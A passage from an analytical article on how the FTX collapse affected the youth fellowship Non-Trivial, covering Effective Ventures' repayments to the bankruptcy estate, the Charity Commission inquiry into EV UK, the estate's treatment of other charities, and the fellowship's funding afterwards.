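EV UK was also a British charity. The estate could sue it in the United States, but EV UK could dispute the American court's authority. If the estate won, it would have had to seize assets in the United States or ask a British court to enforce the judgment. This process is expensive enough to deter small claims, but EV UK had received over $4 million from FTX, which was enough to be worth pursuing. EV UK had also been the sole member of EV US until December 2022, which would have helped the estate argue that an American court had authority.

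Being part of EV UK meant McIntyre's team did not have to hire bankruptcy lawyers or negotiate with the estate. But it also gave Non-Trivial's donors reason to worry that EV UK might use their money to settle claims over FTX's gifts to other projects. That would have been true even if Non-Trivial had never received money from the Future Fund.

### What Effective Ventures repaid

EV UK and EV US together paid the estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures, this was 100% of what they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) later disclosed that EV UK's share was $4,246,503.16; EV US paid the remaining $22.54 million. EV UK recorded its payment as £3,340,021 in its accounts. In return, the estate released EV UK from all possible claims.

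Whether the settlements covered Non-Trivial's grant depends on whether the Future Fund paid it, and to whom. If the Future Fund paid it to EV UK in 2022, EV UK repaid it. If the Future Fund paid someone outside Effective Ventures, the settlements did not cover the money. If it never paid the grant, there was nothing to repay.

The total would also have included a payment to EV US for Non-Trivial, but such a payment now looks unlikely. In an EA Forum thread started by Habryka, a commenter who had read the court papers listed the projects FTX had funded through EV US. Most of the money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, an adviser to large donors. The Atlas Fellowship accounted for $2.5 million, and two other projects for about $750,000 each. A $1 million grant to Non-Trivial would have been larger than either of those two, so the commenter would probably have mentioned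 it.

The FTX Foundation gifts that EV UK reported for the years to June 2022 and June 2023 add up to £4,245,254, almost exactly the number of dollars in the settlement, so EV UK may have printed dollar amounts with pound signs. The ring-fenced fund fits this explanation, since the £3,580,291 that EV UK put into it equals the settlement at about $1.19 to the pound, roughly the rate in mid-November 2022. The pound then rose, which would explain why EV UK had money left over after it paid.

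If the gifts were in dollars, the settlement covered nearly everything the FTX Foundation gave EV UK in those two years. We would also lose one piece of evidence that the Future Fund's grant arrived, because the £813,745 in the ring-fenced fund that seemed to match Non-Trivial's balance would be the result of subtracting dollars from pounds. EV UK would instead have taken about £843,000 ($1 million at the November rate) from Non-Trivial's fund, which fits the fund's low income in the year to June 2023 about equally well.

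Effective Ventures told donors that all the money for the settlements had either come from FTX or been set aside "with the knowledge and support of their original donor". It did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. In the same thread, Effective Ventures also said that none of its projects would have to contribute more, and that it would not use money already donated to a specific project, except for FTX's own gifts.

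The assurance was good news for Non-Trivial's other donors, but Non-Trivial may still have lost money. The assurance excluded money from FTX, which EV UK had set aside before it settled.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and closed it in May 2024. Non-Trivial therefore spent its first year and a half of operation inside a charity under investigation.

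Eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, EV UK had itself reported to the Charity Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and that two of its trustees had ties to them. These were evidently Beckstead and MacAskill, who was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The other trustees excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy, and both resigned from the board during the inquiry.

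EV UK also asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering". In Britain, anyone who handles property they suspect is criminal risks committing an offence, and this defence protects them if they report the suspicion first. EV UK therefore had a reason to freeze FTX's money apart from American bankruptcy law, and could hardly have let Non-Trivial keep spending a Future Fund grant while the request was pending.

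The Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money. It was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the collapse. Until October 2022, trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest when they joined the board. The charity had not followed its own financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The two trustees' double roles made it unclear when they were acting for EV UK and when for the FTX Foundation. But the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's gifts or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

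Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is a generous summary. A commenter on the EA Forum was frustrated that such a central organisation had lacked basic controls. The Commission did not mention Non-Trivial or any other project, but it advised EV UK to make its safeguarding policies more robust after a matter unconnected with FTX. This advice was relevant to Non-Trivial because it is a programme for teenagers.

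### How the estate treated other charities

EV UK's settlement was part of a much larger effort by FTX's lawyers to recover charitable donations. They listed more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. By the spring of 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a bankruptcy examiner's report quoted by Open Philanthropy. If that total includes Effective Ventures' payments, those payments made up almost 40% of it.

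The lawyers decided that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovery, but some recipients of less than $50,000 still got letters asking for the money back. Non-Trivial's grant was 20 times that size, so if it had been independent in 2022, the estate would very likely have contacted it directly.

An independent Non-Trivial might have got better terms. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another charity and sent it on to the charities it recommends in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the other charity each repay half, minus their legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000. But GiveWell had already passed the money on, while EV UK still held a large amount of FTX's money in November 2022 and had little basis for keeping it.

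Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546*, the estate had two years from the start of the case to sue, so the deadline was 11 November 2024. It was still settling with charities shortly before then. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reported a deal with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation on 31 October.

The deadline hardly mattered for EV UK, which the estate had released a year earlier. The deadline matters only if the Future Fund paid Non-Trivial's grant to someone else. That recipient should now be safe too, unless the estate sued before the deadline or the recipient agreed to extend it. The estate might still be able to sue abroad under foreign law, where the time limit may be longer (in New Zealand, for example, it can be six years). This risk is probably small, because a foreign lawsuit over $1 million would be expensive.

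### Effects on the fellowship

Non-Trivial launched despite the collapse. McIntyre opened the first fellowship within weeks of the bankruptcy. By the end of June 2023, the programme had grown to more than 100 fellows per cohort and over 100,000 newsletter subscribers, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). Late that year, it still planned to expand to 700 fellows a year.

Project Solve, another EV UK project for young people, had FTX as its only funder and closed after the collapse. Non-Trivial could have closed too, but it also had Open Philanthropy's grant of about £820,000 from July 2022. That was almost exactly what Non-Trivial spent in the year to June 2023 (£818,442), so it could pay for its first year without the Future Fund.

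Losing the $1 million would therefore not have put Non-Trivial's fund in deficit, but it would have left a smaller reserve. Non-Trivial had £193,585 left at the end of June 2023, less than three months of spending at that year's rate. With another $1 million, it would have had enough for more than a year.

EV UK wrote in its accounts for that year, signed in March 2024, that the projects affected by the bankruptcy had "all adjusted their plans or secured alternative funding". It had raised money from other donors and scaled down some projects' planned spending. It did not name the projects or say what each had done. Non-Trivial may have been one of them, but its growth suggests that it didn't have to cut back much.

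The two grants that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2023 could be the alternative funding. Open Philanthropy ran a programme for Future Fund grantees who had lost money. It reported $753,162 in grants to help individuals change careers, and said it listed the organisations it had helped on other pages. But its pages for Non-Trivial's 2023 grants do not mention FTX, and Non-Trivial was growing and had one main funder, so it would have needed new grants that year anyway. At its later rate of spending, Non-Trivial would have run out of money around November 2023, so an ordinary renewal would have been due when the October grant came. Open Philanthropy might have given less or waited longer if the Future Fund's money had still been there, but there is no direct evidence of this.

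McIntyre could answer many of these questions, but does not appear to have commented publicly on the Future Fund grant or its loss. Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and Mintz found no evidence that any employee, trustee or project leader had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, so the investigation does not reveal what happened to individual grants.

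The collapse also contributed to Non-Trivial's legal separation from EV UK. Effective Ventures said the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of housing so many projects in one organisation "much more salient", which was part of its reason for making them independent. Without the collapse, Non-Trivial might have stayed in EV UK well beyond April 2025.

The collapse also left Non-Trivial with one large funder instead of two. EV UK warned in the same accounts that it depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income, but expected "ample warning" if Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding a project. Good Ventures announced its withdrawals three months later.
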